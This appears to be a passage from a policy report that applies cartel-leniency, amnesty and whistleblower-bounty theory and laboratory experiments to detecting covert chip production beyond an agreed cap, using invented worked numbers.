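Once an investigation begins, amnesty can start what Harrington calls a race to the courthouse. Suppose that inspectors arrive at the fab, the three firms stop the extra production, and the inspectors have a 40 percent chance of proving their case unaided. With a fine of $2 billion per firm, each expects to pay $800 million if nobody confesses. If the rule only halved the confessor's fine, confessing would cost $1 billion, and all three could safely stay silent. Under full amnesty, the first firm to confess pays nothing, so all three rush to confess.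 The other two pay $2 billion each, making the average $1.33 billion across the three firms. Full amnesty therefore leaves them worse off as a group, which also makes the scheme less attractive to join.

The race to confess depends on only the first firm receiving leniency. A firm that confesses while the others stay silent is always first, so a discount for the second firm gives it no added reason to confess. The discount only lowers the average fine when all the firms confess at once. In the example, halving the second firm's fine would cut that average from $1.33 billion to $1 billion. Harrington therefore finds no basis in the model for the European practice of rewarding later applicants, but concedes that extra witnesses may strengthen a case. The model leaves out that benefit because it assumes that one confession is always enough to win the case. The benefit could matter a good deal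 in a chip case, since the memory supplier can prove what it shipped but may know nothing about the wafers.

Harrington also asked how large the discount should be for the first firm to confess, and found that waiving the whole fine was best under fairly mild conditions. Harrington constructed a case in which the confessor should pay 57 percent of the fine, but called the example extreme, and full amnesty performed almost as well there. In 27 variants that were more natural, full amnesty was always best.

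### How amnesty can help the conspirators

Amnesty also lowers the expected cost of joining a scheme, since any member might be the one that escapes the fine. Suppose the inspectors already have overwhelming evidence against the three firms. Without amnesty, each would pay $2 billion. With amnesty, they race to confess and the average fine is again $1.33 billion, so the authority lowers the fines and gains nothing in return.

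With three firms, amnesty for one raises the expected fine if the inspectors have less than a two-thirds chance of winning unaided, and lowers it if their chance is higher. With ten firms, the threshold is 90 percent. Harrington concludes that authorities should refuse amnesty when their case is strong enough, as they do under the American rules, but that the threshold can be surprisingly high. An inspecting body could follow this advice only if firms believed what it said about the strength of its evidence.

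Motta and Polo (2003), in *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution*, studied how an authority with a fixed budget should weigh this drawback. Dividing its staff into smaller teams lets the authority open more investigations but win a smaller share of them. Cartel members can agree in advance that if a case opens they will all confess, pay a reduced fine, compete honestly for a while and then start again. At some levels of enforcement, reduced fines therefore lead to cartels that full fines would have prevented. But confessions make convictions certain and free staff for new cases.

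Motta and Polo find that this benefit outweighs the harm when the budget is too small to prevent cartels outright, and that the authority should then waive the whole fine. An authority rich enough to deter every cartel with full fines should offer no leniency. One with almost no resources gets no confessions, because the firms don't expect to be convicted. An inspecting body might well be in that position if it had only a few inspectors and little access to fabs. In an earlier version of the model, *Leniency Programs and Cartel Prosecution* (1999), Motta and Polo also found that leniency takes staff away from looking for new cartels, because the authority must keep enough people on prosecution to make conviction a real threat.

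Motta and Polo also find that amnesty has no effect unless it remains available after an investigation opens, which is hard to reconcile with the other models. Spagnolo traces this result to their assumption that a firm that cheats on its cartel can no longer be convicted, and so has no need for amnesty. In later models without that assumption, amnesty offered before an investigation also worked. The later models are more realistic for covert chip production, because a fab that stops making extra wafers still has records of the ones it already made.

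Conspirators can also use the threat of confession to hold a scheme together. Spagnolo describes work with Paolo Buccirossi on illegal deals in which one side has to perform before the other. Suppose that the fab delivers a single undeclared batch and the packaging contractor then refuses to pay the $300 million it owes. The fab can't sue, but a partial discount for confessing can give it a credible threat. Say a confessor pays a reduced fine of $100 million and hands over whatever it received from the deal. With a 10 percent chance of detection, staying silent carries an expected fine of $200 million, so an unpaid fab would rather confess. Once the fab has been paid, confessing would cost it $400 million, so it would stay silent. The contractor knows this and pays.

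A reward would prevent this arrangement. If the authority paid a confessor $150 million instead of charging it $100 million, the fab would gain by confessing even after the contractor had paid. A contractor who foresaw this would not take part. Moderate leniency can thus be worse than none for one-off deals, which are a plausible form of covert chip production.

### Rewards paid from partners' fines

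*Divide et Impera* proposes rewarding the first firm to confess with all the fines its partners pay, so taxpayers don't fund the reward. If fines are high enough, the threat of confession can deter every scheme without any inspections. In the example, a scheme that inspectors never found would be worth $5 billion to each firm. A firm that confessed would keep $500 million and collect its two partners' fines, so confessing would be more profitable than continuing if each fine were above $2.25 billion. With fines of $2 billion, the reward is slightly too small, and inspectors need a more than 2.5 percent chance of finding the scheme each year to deter it.

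The proposal assumes that the authority can collect the fines. Suppose the memory supplier confesses and the host state shields the fab from its fine. The reward then comes from the packaging contractor alone and is at most $2 billion. That is too little if inspectors have a 10 percent chance of finding the scheme each year; the chance would have to exceed 12.5 percent. To guard against this, the authority could take deposits from each firm in advance, if the firms' governments allowed it.

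Another problem with large rewards is that firms can agree in advance to confess. In *On the Design of Leniency Programs*, Chen and Rey (2012) modelled two rivals who collude, report themselves, share the benefit of leniency over time and then collude again. If the reward equals the partner's fine, the two firms can do this every year at no net cost. Spagnolo had argued that firms cannot exploit a reward no larger than their partners' fines, since the group gets back at most what it paid. Chen and Rey agree that it gets back no more than that, but point out that it still keeps the profits of its scheme.

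In their model, more generosity encourages a firm to betray a silent partner but also makes confessing in turns more profitable, and the best rule balances these two dangers. The ideal share of the fine to waive is (1 − p) / (1 − δ/2), where a share above one means a reward. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 and a detection chance (p) of 10 percent, the share is 1.64, so the confessor should pay no fine and receive a reward worth 64 percent of one. Spagnolo's rule would give it a reward worth 100 percent. The ideal share falls as inspectors become more effective, and at a detection chance of 45 percent plain amnesty is enough.

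The same problem affects the three chip firms. If they all confess every year, two of them pay $2 billion each and one collects the reward. As a group they earn $1.5 billion and pay $4 billion, so confessing every year becomes profitable once the reward exceeds $2.5 billion. At a 10 percent chance of detection, that is also the reward needed to break a silent scheme. A reward of $3 billion would persuade a silent partner to confess, but three firms that planned to take turns collecting it could still make $500 million a year between them.

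Higher fines solve this more reliably than higher rewards. With fines of $3 billion and the same chance of detection, a reward of $1.5 billion would break the silent scheme, while taking turns confessing would be profitable only if the reward exceeded $4.5 billion. The authority would therefore have a wide range of rewards to choose from.

Preventing the firms from restarting the scheme also helps. Chen and Rey find that close supervision for a period after exposure strengthens deterrence and allows the authority to offer more generous terms. Inspectors can monitor a fab more easily than a price because they can count wafers and seal machines, so firms taking turns to confess seems a smaller danger for chips than for cartels. That danger would return if a host state let its fab confess for the money and then kept the inspectors out.

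Refusing amnesty to repeat offenders fails badly in Chen and Rey's model. Two firms could confess once, use up their eligibility and then collude safely, because neither could gain by reporting the other. Close supervision reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Extending amnesty to both firms also fails, because it makes joint confession so cheap that the authority does best to offer no leniency.

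### Why more confessions need not mean fewer schemes

The number of leniency applications can be a misleading sign that a program works, though authorities often cite it as evidence. *When Can We Expect a Corporate Leniency Program to Result in Fewer Cartels?* (Harrington and Chang, 2015) shows why. It models a population of industries in which cartels form, collapse and form again, and an authority whose success rate falls as its caseload grows.

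In their model, firms apply for leniency when their cartel is already collapsing, because they no longer have future profits to protect and only have fines to avoid. This fits a researcher's count, reported by Harrington and Chang, of 110 European cases that had a successful leniency applicant between 1996 and 2012. The application came before the cartel had ended in only 13 of them.

These confessions take up staff time that could go to pursuing active cartels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inspecting body can handle ten cases a year. Without amnesty, all ten involve active schemes, and it wins half of them and stops five schemes. After it introduces amnesty, six firms confess to schemes that have already ended, and each confession takes as long to handle as any other case. The body wins all six of those cases and two of the remaining four, so convictions rise from five to eight,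 but the number of active schemes it stops falls from five to two.

Leniency also deters some firms from starting a scheme, because they know that when it ends, somebody will probably confess and the rest will be fined. Harrington and Chang find that leniency leads to more cartels overall if fines are too low for this deterrent to matter and confessions take up enough staff time. It leads to fewer if the authority can process confessions quickly, or if it was catching almost nobody before, because confessions then displace little useful work. A new inspecting body might be catching almost nobody in its first years.

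The effect also differs between industries. In Harrington and Chang's simulations, leniency shortened the lives of unstable cartels, whose members had much to gain by cheating, but could lengthen the lives of the most stable ones. Chip suppliers that don't compete have almost nothing to gain by cheating one another, so by this measure their schemes would be among the most stable. A leniency program that overloaded its staff could therefore make these schemes safer than they were before.

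### A firm with no partners

All of these models assume at least two wrongdoers. A company that designs, fabricates and packages its own chips, and buys its memory under a plausible excuse, may have no partner that knows about the breach and could confess first.

The authority also can't use partners' fines to reward a fab that acted alone. At a 10 percent detection chance, a lone fab with the profits in the example would still want more than $2.5 billion to confess, and member governments would have to pay it. Such an offer would encourage fabs to break the cap, confess and collect the reward.

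Even plain amnesty is risky here. If the fab may keep the current year's profit, it can make undeclared chips, confess in December and keep $500 million. It could do this even with a 30 percent yearly chance of detection, at which the fine would have deterred it without amnesty. Three partners can't use amnesty this way, because two of them would have to pay the fine.

The authority could close the loophole by making the confessor surrender its profit. But then a lone firm would confess only if it put the chance of discovery above 25 percent, where the expected fine exceeds the year's profit. A firm that expected that much risk at the outset would not have started, so a firm would confess only after a surprise raised its estimate, such as a new inspection power or learning that an engineer had copied the production logs.

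Leniency still has a more modest use against lone offenders. Motta and Polo cite Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who showed that someone who has committed a single, finished offence will report it if the reduced fine is no higher than the expected one. A fab that had made one undeclared batch and stopped would therefore confess and pay just under $200 million rather than run a 10 percent risk of paying $2 billion. Leniency would hardly change its incentive to make the batch, but inspectors would learn that the chips existed and could start looking for them. A fab still profiting from covert production would refuse the same offer, because confessing would also end its future profits.

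If the host state has promised to reimburse any fine, the firm's expected penalty is zero, so amnesty offers it no benefit, whether or not it has partners. People who work inside the fab may still have their own reasons to talk.

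## Theory: when an employee who knows will speak

An employee who learns of covert chip production faces a different choice from the firm's. Most employees have no share of the scheme's profits to protect, but they can lose a career and, in some countries, their freedom. The choice is easier to analyze if everything on both sides has a price. An insider will then report a violation if

qB + m > L + J + D

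B is the bounty, and q is the chance of receiving it. The moral motive, m, is how much the insider would give up to expose the violation. The deterrents are the lost career (L), the risk of prosecution (J) and the danger to the insider and their family (D).

Suppose that the inspecting body investigates 60 percent of such reports, proves a violation in 70 percent of those cases and collects the fine in half of the cases it proves. (These figures, like those in the other examples below, are invented.) The chance of payment, q, is then 21 percent, so a $10 million bounty has an expected value of about $2 million when the insider decides whether to report. If the host state shields the fab from every fine, q is zero unless somebody else funds the bounty.

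Suppose an engineer earns $125,000 a year and has 15 working years left. With the discount factor of 0.9 from the earlier examples, losing that career costs about $1 million. A 5 percent chance of a prison term that the engineer would pay $10 million to avoid adds $500,000. Leaving physical danger aside, the costs total $1.5 million, and the engineer would report for the money alone. If the chance of prison were 50 percent, the costs would be $6 million and the bounty would have to be nearly $30 million.

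Conscience can lead an employee to speak even when the reward is too small to offset the risk. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* reports that, in survey data on more than 42,000 US government employees, moral concerns mattered more than fear of reprisal in decisions to report wrongdoing. According to *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, the philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if defectors lose little and gain a lot. By that standard, a conspiracy to make the same covert batch of chips could be far more defectible in one country than in another.

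### The price of silence

A bounty can hurt a firm even if nobody claims it. Aubert, Rey and Kovacic (2005), in *The Impact of Leniency and Whistleblowing Programs on Cartels*, modelled a cartel in which each firm has n employees with evidence. Any of them can collect a bounty of B by reporting, so the firm must make staying silent worth at least B to each. The authority may pay only the first person who reports, but the firm must buy off all n employees because it can't know who that would be.

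With 300 insiders and a bounty B of $10 million, the firm could have to pay up to $3 billion for their silence. It would owe that much every year if the whole group were replaced annually. Permanent staff cost less, because the firm can pay each of them a yearly bonus of (1 − δ)B for as long as they keep quiet. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, that is $1 million per person, or $300 million a year.

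In the earlier example, each of the three chip firms expected to net $300 million a year when inspectors had a 10 percent chance of finding the scheme. A firm with 300 such insiders would have none of that money left.

Bounties also work better alongside amnesty. In the model, a firm that betrays its partners without amnesty still has to pay its own staff not to report what it did before. A bounty for permanent staff therefore makes the scheme less profitable without making betrayal more tempting. Once amnesty is available, a firm that confesses avoids both the fine and the silence payments. Each of the three chip firms needed a reward of $2.5 billion to confess. If each had to pay more than 250 insiders the full price for their silence, amnesty without a reward would be enough.

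The full price is an upper limit, however, because Aubert and colleagues treat B as the bounty net of whatever the informant expects to suffer. The engineer above expects $2 million from reporting and $1.5 million in costs, so $500,000 is enough to keep them quiet if conscience plays no part. Paying 300 such people would cost $150 million, which the firm could easily afford. An insider with a strong enough conscience may refuse any amount the firm would consider paying.

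If threats raise each insider's expected cost of speaking by another $500,000, the firm doesn't have to pay them anything. A firm can also influence m by giving staff housing and shares, or by persuading them that the extra chips are vital to their country. An engineer who believes that may feel a duty to keep quiet.

The firm's most effective response is to tell fewer people. Reducing the informed group from 300 to 30 cuts the yearly bill at the full price from $300 million to $30 million. Aubert and colleagues expect firms to restrict information even when this makes them less productive, and to keep informed employees they would otherwise replace, because a departing employee must be paid off in full. Firms may also respond through hiring, and De Mot (2024), in *Whistle‐blowing and the incentive to hire*, examines the productivity they lose this way. De Mot finds that rewards based on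 the new worker's productivity do better than rewards based on the employer's gain from the offence.

A bounty also gives employees who only suspect a violation a reason to investigate. Suppose that looking through production records would cost a test engineer $100,000 in effort and risk, and that proof would be worth $1 million. The engineer will look only if they put the chance of a violation above 10 percent. A guilty firm can try to keep suspicion below that level by behaving as an honest firm would, and in the model it may even make an investment it doesn't want in order to look honest. Publishing each fab's quota would make it harder for a guilty firm to avoid suspicion this way.

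### The chance that at least one person reports

Suppose each insider has the same chance, p, of reporting in any given year, and each decides independently. One insider stays silent for a year with probability 1 − p. If N insiders all have to stay silent for t years, the probability is (1 − p) multiplied by itself Nt times. The chance of at least one report is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

If each insider has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting in a given year (p), 300 insiders have about a 59 percent chance of producing a report within three years, while 30 have about a 9 percent chance. A bounty that tripled p would raise the chance to about 93 percent with 300 insiders, but only to about 24 percent with 30. A firm that cuts its number of insiders to a tenth offsets a roughly tenfold rise in p.

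It is a strong assumption that insiders decide independently, because those at one firm share the same managers, police and news. Suppose the average p is still 0.1 percent, but there is an even chance that a recent arrest has frightened everyone into silence, and otherwise p is 0.2 percent for all of them. The chance of a report from 300 insiders then drops from 59 to 42 percent. If nine firms in ten could guarantee silence and staff at the tenth had a p of 1 percent, the chance would drop to 10 percent. Firms also choose whom to tell, presumably people who are unlikely to talk.

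Each insider may hope that somebody else will take the risk, in which case p falls as N grows. A bounty that goes only to the first informant works against this by giving insiders a reason to report before others do, much as amnesty does for firms.

One report may also not be enough. If the inspecting body needed reports from two people, the chance that it could act with 300 insiders would be about 23 percent instead of 59. With 30 insiders, it would be less than half a percent.

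### What exposed secrets say about leak rates

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) is the best-known attempt to estimate p from real cases. Grimes wanted to show that huge scientific hoaxes would soon come to light. Grimes used three secrets that insiders had exposed, and assumed that each had at least an even chance of leaking by the time it did.

The US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program lasted about six years before Edward Snowden revealed it, and Grimes counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as insiders. The Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis, lasted 25 years by his count, with 6,700 insiders. Faulty forensic work at the FBI lasted six years, with 500 insiders. The resulting estimates of p range from about 4 to 245 in a million per person per year.

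The 0.1 percent used above is four times the highest of these estimates and more than 200 times the lowest. The chance that 300 insiders would produce a report in three years is about 20 percent at the highest rate and about 0.4 percent at the lowest.

These rates are very uncertain, and the known problems bias them in different directions. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes could only study secrets that came out, and nobody knows how many never did. This probably makes the estimates too high. Counting an agency's entire staff makes the estimates too low, because most of those people knew nothing. Grimes mentions that 28 agents were directly involved in the FBI's hair analysis. If only those 28 knew, the same method gives a p of about 0.4 percent, well above the figure in the example.

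Hagen also disputes the assumption that a single leak is enough. Before Snowden came forward with documents, an AT&T technician and two NSA employees had disclosed parts of the agency's surveillance, with little effect. Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded, and a group that included another Public Health Service employee wrote to two national newspapers without result. A chip inspection body would at least have a duty to read the reports it receives, but it too might set aside a report without documents.

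Hagen also points out, following the philosopher M Dentith, that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator, but he adds that they worked inside the institutions concerned. This is a reason to count everyone at a fab who understands what is happening, including people who took no part in it.

The paper also contained a mathematical error. A reader, nmrqip (2016), noticed in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that the formula allowed the chance that a secret had already leaked to fall when the number of conspirators shrank over time. Grimes fixed this in a *Correction* (2016), which did not change the results for a constant number of people. Another reader in the same discussion objected that three estimates, one more than 50 times the others, could not support a general value of p. That objection seems right. The formula is useful for comparing a large scheme with a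 small one, or a weak bounty with a strong one, but nobody can say what p would be at a fab.

### False reports

A large bounty may tempt people to invent violations. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, modelled an employee who can report a firm whether or not it is guilty. A court then decides whether to convict the firm, and sometimes makes mistakes. The employee receives the bounty if the court convicts, and pays a penalty for a false report, f, if it acquits. The firm retaliates either way, causing the employee a loss of P.

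Suppose the court reaches the wrong verdict with probability e, whether the firm is guilty or innocent. An employee of a guilty firm will report it if (1 − e)B − ef exceeds P. An employee of an innocent firm will not report it if eB − (1 − e)f is no greater than P. The bounty B must therefore exceed (P + ef) / (1 − e) but not (P + (1 − e)f) / e. The table shows the bounties that satisfy both conditions when the penalty for a false report, f, is $1 million.

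| | Court is wrong 10% of the time | Court is wrong 40% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No retaliation | $0.1 million to $9 million | $0.7 million to $1.5 million |
| Retaliation that costs $2 million | $2.3 million to $29 million | $4 million to $6.5 million |

A $10 million bounty would work well in the bottom left case. In the bottom right case, it would attract false reports unless the penalty for filing one rose to about $3.3 million. Few engineers could pay that much. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that programs with large bounties need criminal penalties for fabricated evidence.

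Requiring stronger proof reduces wrongful convictions but means that courts acquit more guilty firms. Nobody reports if the standard is too strict, but if it is too lax everybody does, and firms have less reason to obey the law because they will be accused anyway. Only greater accuracy reduces both kinds of error. The paper concludes that bounties are not viable where courts are imprecise and protection is weak.

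For chips, how accurately inspectors could check a report would depend mostly on their access. They could check a report about a declared fab fairly well if they could count wafers and read test logs, but not if the host state kept them out. The model also covers only employees who want money. A rival chipmaker or a foreign intelligence service might fabricate a report to get inspectors into a competitor's fab, and a fine on the supposed informant would hardly deter it.

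Honest tips can get lost among too many poor ones. In *Noise Reduction*, Casey and Niblett compare programs in which an agency screens tips with programs in which informants take their own cases to court, and argue that the court-based approach can produce better information. That approach would require an independent court with jurisdiction over the fab.

The risk of false reports also affects how large the bounty should be. In *A theory of whistleblower rewards*, Yehonatan Givati finds that the best reward rises with the informant's personal sacrifice only up to a point. Beyond that, presumably, the reward needed would attract too many false claims. Givati also finds that paying informants is better than employing investigators if the risk of false reports is small enough. Engineers in a hostile host state stand to lose a great deal by informing, so they may be in the range where raising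 the bounty further does more harm than good.

### Protecting informants by acting unpredictably

If inspectors visit a fab only after a tip, the manager can infer from any visit that somebody talked. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, by Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel, models this problem as a game between an authority, a suspected wrongdoer and a potential informant. The wrongdoer can threaten to retaliate against the informant if the authority intervenes. An authority that reacts too readily to tips makes this threat more effective, so informants stop reporting.

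Suppose a manager warns the night shift that everyone on it will suffer if inspectors arrive. If inspectors come only after tips, the manager never has to carry out the threat as long as it keeps the staff quiet. If inspectors also come at random, the manager has to punish people who said nothing or abandon the threat. Workers who may be punished anyway have less reason to stay silent.

Random visits can help hide whether an employee has tipped off inspectors. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a tip in any month, and inspectors visit in 75 percent of the months with a tip and 25 percent of the months without one. When they arrive, the chance that someone tipped them off is only 14 percent. The drawback is that inspectors don't act on a quarter of tips in the month they receive them, and most of their visits are made without a tip.

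Muço (2019), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, suggests that random audits could encourage informants by giving them plausible deniability and by making it more likely that someone will listen. Declared fabs suit this approach because inspectors would visit them routinely, and a tip need only change which room they enter or which logs they open. An undeclared fab gets no routine visits, so inspectors would need another plausible reason to go there, such as satellite images.

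Unpredictability also protects informants less when few employees know about the covert production. If a tip leads inspectors straight to a falsified yield report that only four people have seen, the manager has four suspects. A firm that cuts the number of informed staff to save on silence payments also makes the remaining insiders easier to identify, and so easier to frighten.

### Conscience, money and the temptation to wait

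Heyes and Kapur, in *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, studied informants who receive no money. They modeled several psychological theories of whistleblowing and found that how readily a regulator should act on tips, and how heavily it should punish offenders, depends on which theory is true. In general, the regulator should not impose the largest possible penalty, nor should it routinely pursue every complaint, even if pursuit costs nothing. Motives could well matter at a fab too. An engineer who acts from conscience may hesitate to report a violation if the penalty would put thousands of colleagues out of work, whereas someone with a grudge might not.

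A bounty might also weaken an engineer's moral motive to report, if being paid makes a brave act feel mercenary. Suppose that motive is worth $300,000 to the engineer and the chance of collecting a bounty is 20 percent. A $500,000 bounty adds $100,000 to the value of reporting. If it also halves the moral motive, it takes away $150,000, and the engineer becomes less likely to report. A $10 million bounty adds $2 million, far more than the entire moral motive is worth. This crowding out is therefore mainly a danger with small bounties. It may not be common, since Buccirossi and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment on tax evasion that found little sign of it.

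Large bounties can also discourage early complaints inside the firm. *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (2018) notes that many employees first complain internally without expecting money, which can stop an offence before the harm grows. In a model by Iwasaki (2025), raising the outside reward at first makes internal reports more likely, but beyond a certain point they decline to zero.

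It would probably matter little if employees stopped reporting covert chip production internally. Buccirossi and colleagues find that when top managers are involved in an offence, they can use an internal reporting channel to learn who knows about it and pay that person to keep quiet. A fab could hardly exceed its cap for long without its senior managers knowing, so a whistleblower program for chip production should not require staff to complain internally first.

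A bounty that rises with the fine also gives insiders a reason to let the violation grow. Suppose a fab makes the same number of illegal chips every year and the fine is proportional to the total. Waiting from the first year to the second doubles the bounty, and waiting until the third raises it by another 50 percent. But money received a year later is worth 10 percent less, inspectors have a 10 percent chance each year of finding the scheme, and another insider might report first. With p at 0.1 percent, the chance that another insider reports in a given year is about 26 percent in a group of 300 and 3 percent in a group of 30.

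An insider who cared only about the bounty would then report after two years in the large group and after four in the small one. If the others are also waiting, each insider is less likely to lose the bounty to one of them and can wait longer, while chips continue to leave the fab.

A fixed bounty would remove the gain from waiting, but it would no longer pay more for exposing a bigger violation. Alternatively, the inspecting body could keep the bounty proportional to the fine but count only the chips made up to perhaps three months after the insider learned of the scheme. It would then need to establish when the insider found out, and the insider would have an incentive to misstate the date.

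## Laboratory experiments on leniency and bounties

Authorities can count only the cartels they find, so they cannot tell from a rise in confessions whether there are fewer cartels. In laboratory experiments, researchers see every secret agreement and can change one rule at a time. However, the participants are students who play the role of firms for a few euros.

### How researchers stage a cartel

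Each student plays a firm without knowing who plays the others. At the start of a round, each student chooses whether to discuss prices. If everyone in the market agrees, a chat window opens in which they can settle on a common price. That counts as forming a cartel, and a computer acting as the competition authority may then discover it and fine them. The agreed price isn't binding, so each student sets a price privately and can undercut the others. In some sessions, students can also report the cartel. The researchers pay the students in cash according to their profits.

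Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008), in *Laboratory Evidence on the Effectiveness of Corporate Leniency Programs*, used markets of three firms. Each firm had a production cost of 100 and chose a price from 101 to 110. The firm with the lowest price made the only sale, and firms that tied for lowest shared it. If all three charged 110, each earned 3.3 points, but if one dropped to 109, it earned 9 points and the others earned nothing. Without collusion, undercutting should push the price down to 101.

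### Leniency in markets of three

Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten (2007) reported the first experiment of this kind in *Blowing the Whistle*. Subjects acted as firms in groups of three and each set a price only once. One version banned communication. The others let subjects talk for ten minutes first but fined convicted firms 10 percent of their revenue, with either no discount for confessing, leniency, or a bonus for the confessor taken from the others' fines. Leniency led to fewer cartels and lower prices than fines alone. More cartels formed with the bonus than under fines alone, although theory predicts that the bonus deters them. The researchers suspected that some subjects drew the others into a cartel only to report it and collect the bonus.

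People who will never deal with each other again have little to lose by confessing, so a single-round experiment probably overstates how well leniency works. Hinloopen and Soetevent therefore put 156 Amsterdam undergraduates in 52 groups of three that stayed together for at least 20 rounds. With no antitrust authority, groups that could discuss prices did so in 47 percent of rounds. A 15 percent chance of detection, with a fine of 10 percent of revenue, reduced that share to 27 percent. Adding leniency reduced it to 13 percent.

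The leniency rule waived the whole fine for the first firm to report and half of it for the second. Someone undercut the agreed price in 97 percent of the cartels that formed under this rule, compared with about 75 percent under the other rules. At least one member reported the cartel in 78 percent of cases, and no cartel lasted more than one round. Only about half of the subjects who had successfully undercut their partners applied for leniency, although it would have protected them from the fine.

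Under leniency, about a tenth of the subjects never agreed to discuss prices. This may have helped prevent cartels, since each one needed all three members. A covert chip scheme that depends on one particular memory supplier would be similarly vulnerable to that supplier's refusal.

### Adding a reward

Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2012), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, made betrayal more realistic by letting a firm that undercut its partner report the cartel before the partner saw the new price. They recruited 390 students in Stockholm and Rome, 294 of them for the four main treatments. The students played in pairs, with an 85 percent chance of keeping the same partner after each round.

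Two competing firms would be expected to charge 3 each and earn 100 points a round. If both charged 9, each earned 180. If one cheated by charging 7, it earned 296 and its partner earned 20. Where fines applied, a cartel had a 10 percent chance of discovery each round. If it was discovered, each member paid 200 points, worth about €1.

| | No enforcement | Fines only | Leniency | Leniency with a reward |
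| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Markets with a cartel | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Members who undercut the agreed price | 56% | 42% | 37% | 78% |
| Average price inside cartels | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Average price in all markets | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

Leniency more than halved the number of cartels compared with fines alone, but the surviving cartels were steadier and charged more than cartels that faced no enforcement. Bigoni and colleagues think subjects were afraid of ruining a partnership for good. After a cheat had reported the cartel, the pair almost never formed another. Subjects who broke up a working cartel earned an average of 119 points a round afterwards under leniency, compared with 160 under fines alone. A chip cap limits output rather than prices, so fewer schemes would be a clear gain. But a scheme that survived because its partners feared a permanent break could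 go on making chips for years.

When there were fines but no leniency, 29 percent of subjects whose partner undercut them reported the cartel, even though they had to pay the full fine themselves. The threat of being reported kept prices high. In a version played in Rome without the option to report, the average cartel price was 3.6 instead of 5.0. Subjects also punished cheats they would never meet again, which suggests anger more than calculation. The researchers doubt that this matters much in real cartels, which have heavier penalties and more members.

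In the reward treatment, a lone reporter paid nothing and received the partner's 200-point fine. Subjects reported 118 of the 120 cartels in the round they formed. The paper describes the resulting prices as competitive. They averaged 4.0, which is above the theoretical 3 but within the range that pairs without a cartel charged. Most of these cartels were traps, formed by someone who meant to cheat and report at once. Pairs formed a cartel and charged a high price in its first round in 1.7 percent of the rounds in which they could form one, compared with 5.3 percent under leniency alone.

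This effect is stronger than repeated-game theory predicts. A loyal partner gained 80 points a round from the cartel and expected to lose 20 in fines. With an 85 percent chance of another round together, loyalty was worth 400 points. Cheating and reporting was worth 196 points under leniency and 396 with the reward. Two calculating partners could therefore barely have kept a cartel going even with the reward, but almost none of the students trusted each other enough to do so.

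No pair took turns collecting the reward, which is the abuse that Chen and Rey warn about in their model. But the subjects could exchange only proposed prices, and taking turns would be much easier to arrange in conversation.

The same rules also produced different results in the two cities. Under leniency, 22 percent of the Rome students tried to discuss prices when they first met a partner, compared with 53 percent in Stockholm. Under fines alone, the figures were 71 percent in Rome and 66 percent in Stockholm. Rome had only one session per treatment, so the difference could be due to chance. But the gap under leniency is large for two groups of European students, and engineers in Hsinchu or Shanghai might differ from both.

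In another session, Bigoni and colleagues barred the firm that had proposed the cartel from leniency, much as American rules exclude a cartel's leader. The number of cartels stayed the same, and prices rose. A two-firm cartel is the worst case for this rule, because only one firm can confess. Clemens and Rau (2018), in *Do Discriminatory Leniency Policies Fight Hard-Core Cartels?*, also found that excluding ringleaders made collusion more stable. These results favor letting the organizer of a covert chip scheme apply for amnesty, especially when the organizer has only one or two partners.

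### High fines when inspectors see nothing

In *Trust, Leniency, and Deterrence* (2015), the same team later separated the effect of the fine's size from that of the chance of detection. With leniency available, high fines deterred cartels even when the authority had no chance of finding one on its own. Subjects stayed out of cartels mainly because they feared a partner would cheat and report them. Without leniency, the chance of detection and the expected fine mattered most.

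Amnesty may deter firms from joining a covert scheme even when inspectors cannot detect it themselves, because a betrayed partner can report it. The simplest model leaves out this possibility and therefore finds that amnesty adds nothing in such cases. A firm that cheats its partners and does not confess first may have to pay the full fine, and every firm knows this when deciding whether to join. This is encouraging for an inspecting body with little access to fabs, but it depends on a fine that can be collected and on partners who can gain by cheating each other, which chip suppliers often can't.

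### Free conversation and lawsuits

Most of these experiments let subjects exchange only numbers. In *The Effects of Private Damage Claims on Cartel Activity*, Bodnar, Fremerey and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when subjects can chat. They had 192 students in Düsseldorf play in groups of three, using nearly the same pricing game as in Amsterdam. Leniency was available throughout.

Cartels lasted much longer when their members could chat. In groups that could only propose prices, 46 percent of cartel members reported their cartel, and the average cartel lasted one round. In groups that could chat, 10 percent reported, and the average cartel lasted 6.6 rounds. One group agreed in the first round to always charge 110, never discuss prices again and never report. If the authority later caught them, they could keep charging 110 without another illegal conversation.

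In *The Leniency Rule Revisited*, Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen (2021) let subjects communicate freely and had another participant play the authority, judging from the messages and prices whether a cartel existed. Leniency made no difference to the number of cartels. This is probably the most worrying result for exposing covert chip production, because a fab and its suppliers talk every day for legitimate reasons and can give each other reassurances that the subjects in Stockholm and Rome could not.

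The Düsseldorf experiment was mainly about customers' lawsuits. Lufthansa exposed the air-cargo cartel and paid no fine, but Deutsche Bahn then sued it for €1.76 billion. Bodnar and colleagues imitated this risk by changing the rules halfway through the session. From then on, members of an exposed cartel would almost certainly have to pay 60 percent of the overcharge accumulated over its lifetime, whether or not they had confessed.

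The share of rounds with a cartel fell from 24 to 6 percent in groups that could only propose prices, and from 33 to 16 percent in groups that could chat. But the remaining cartels lasted longer, and fewer of their members confessed. Reporting fell from 46 to 30 percent in the groups without chat and from 10 percent to zero in the groups with chat, where average prices also rose slightly. These last comparisons are rough because so few cartels formed after the change.

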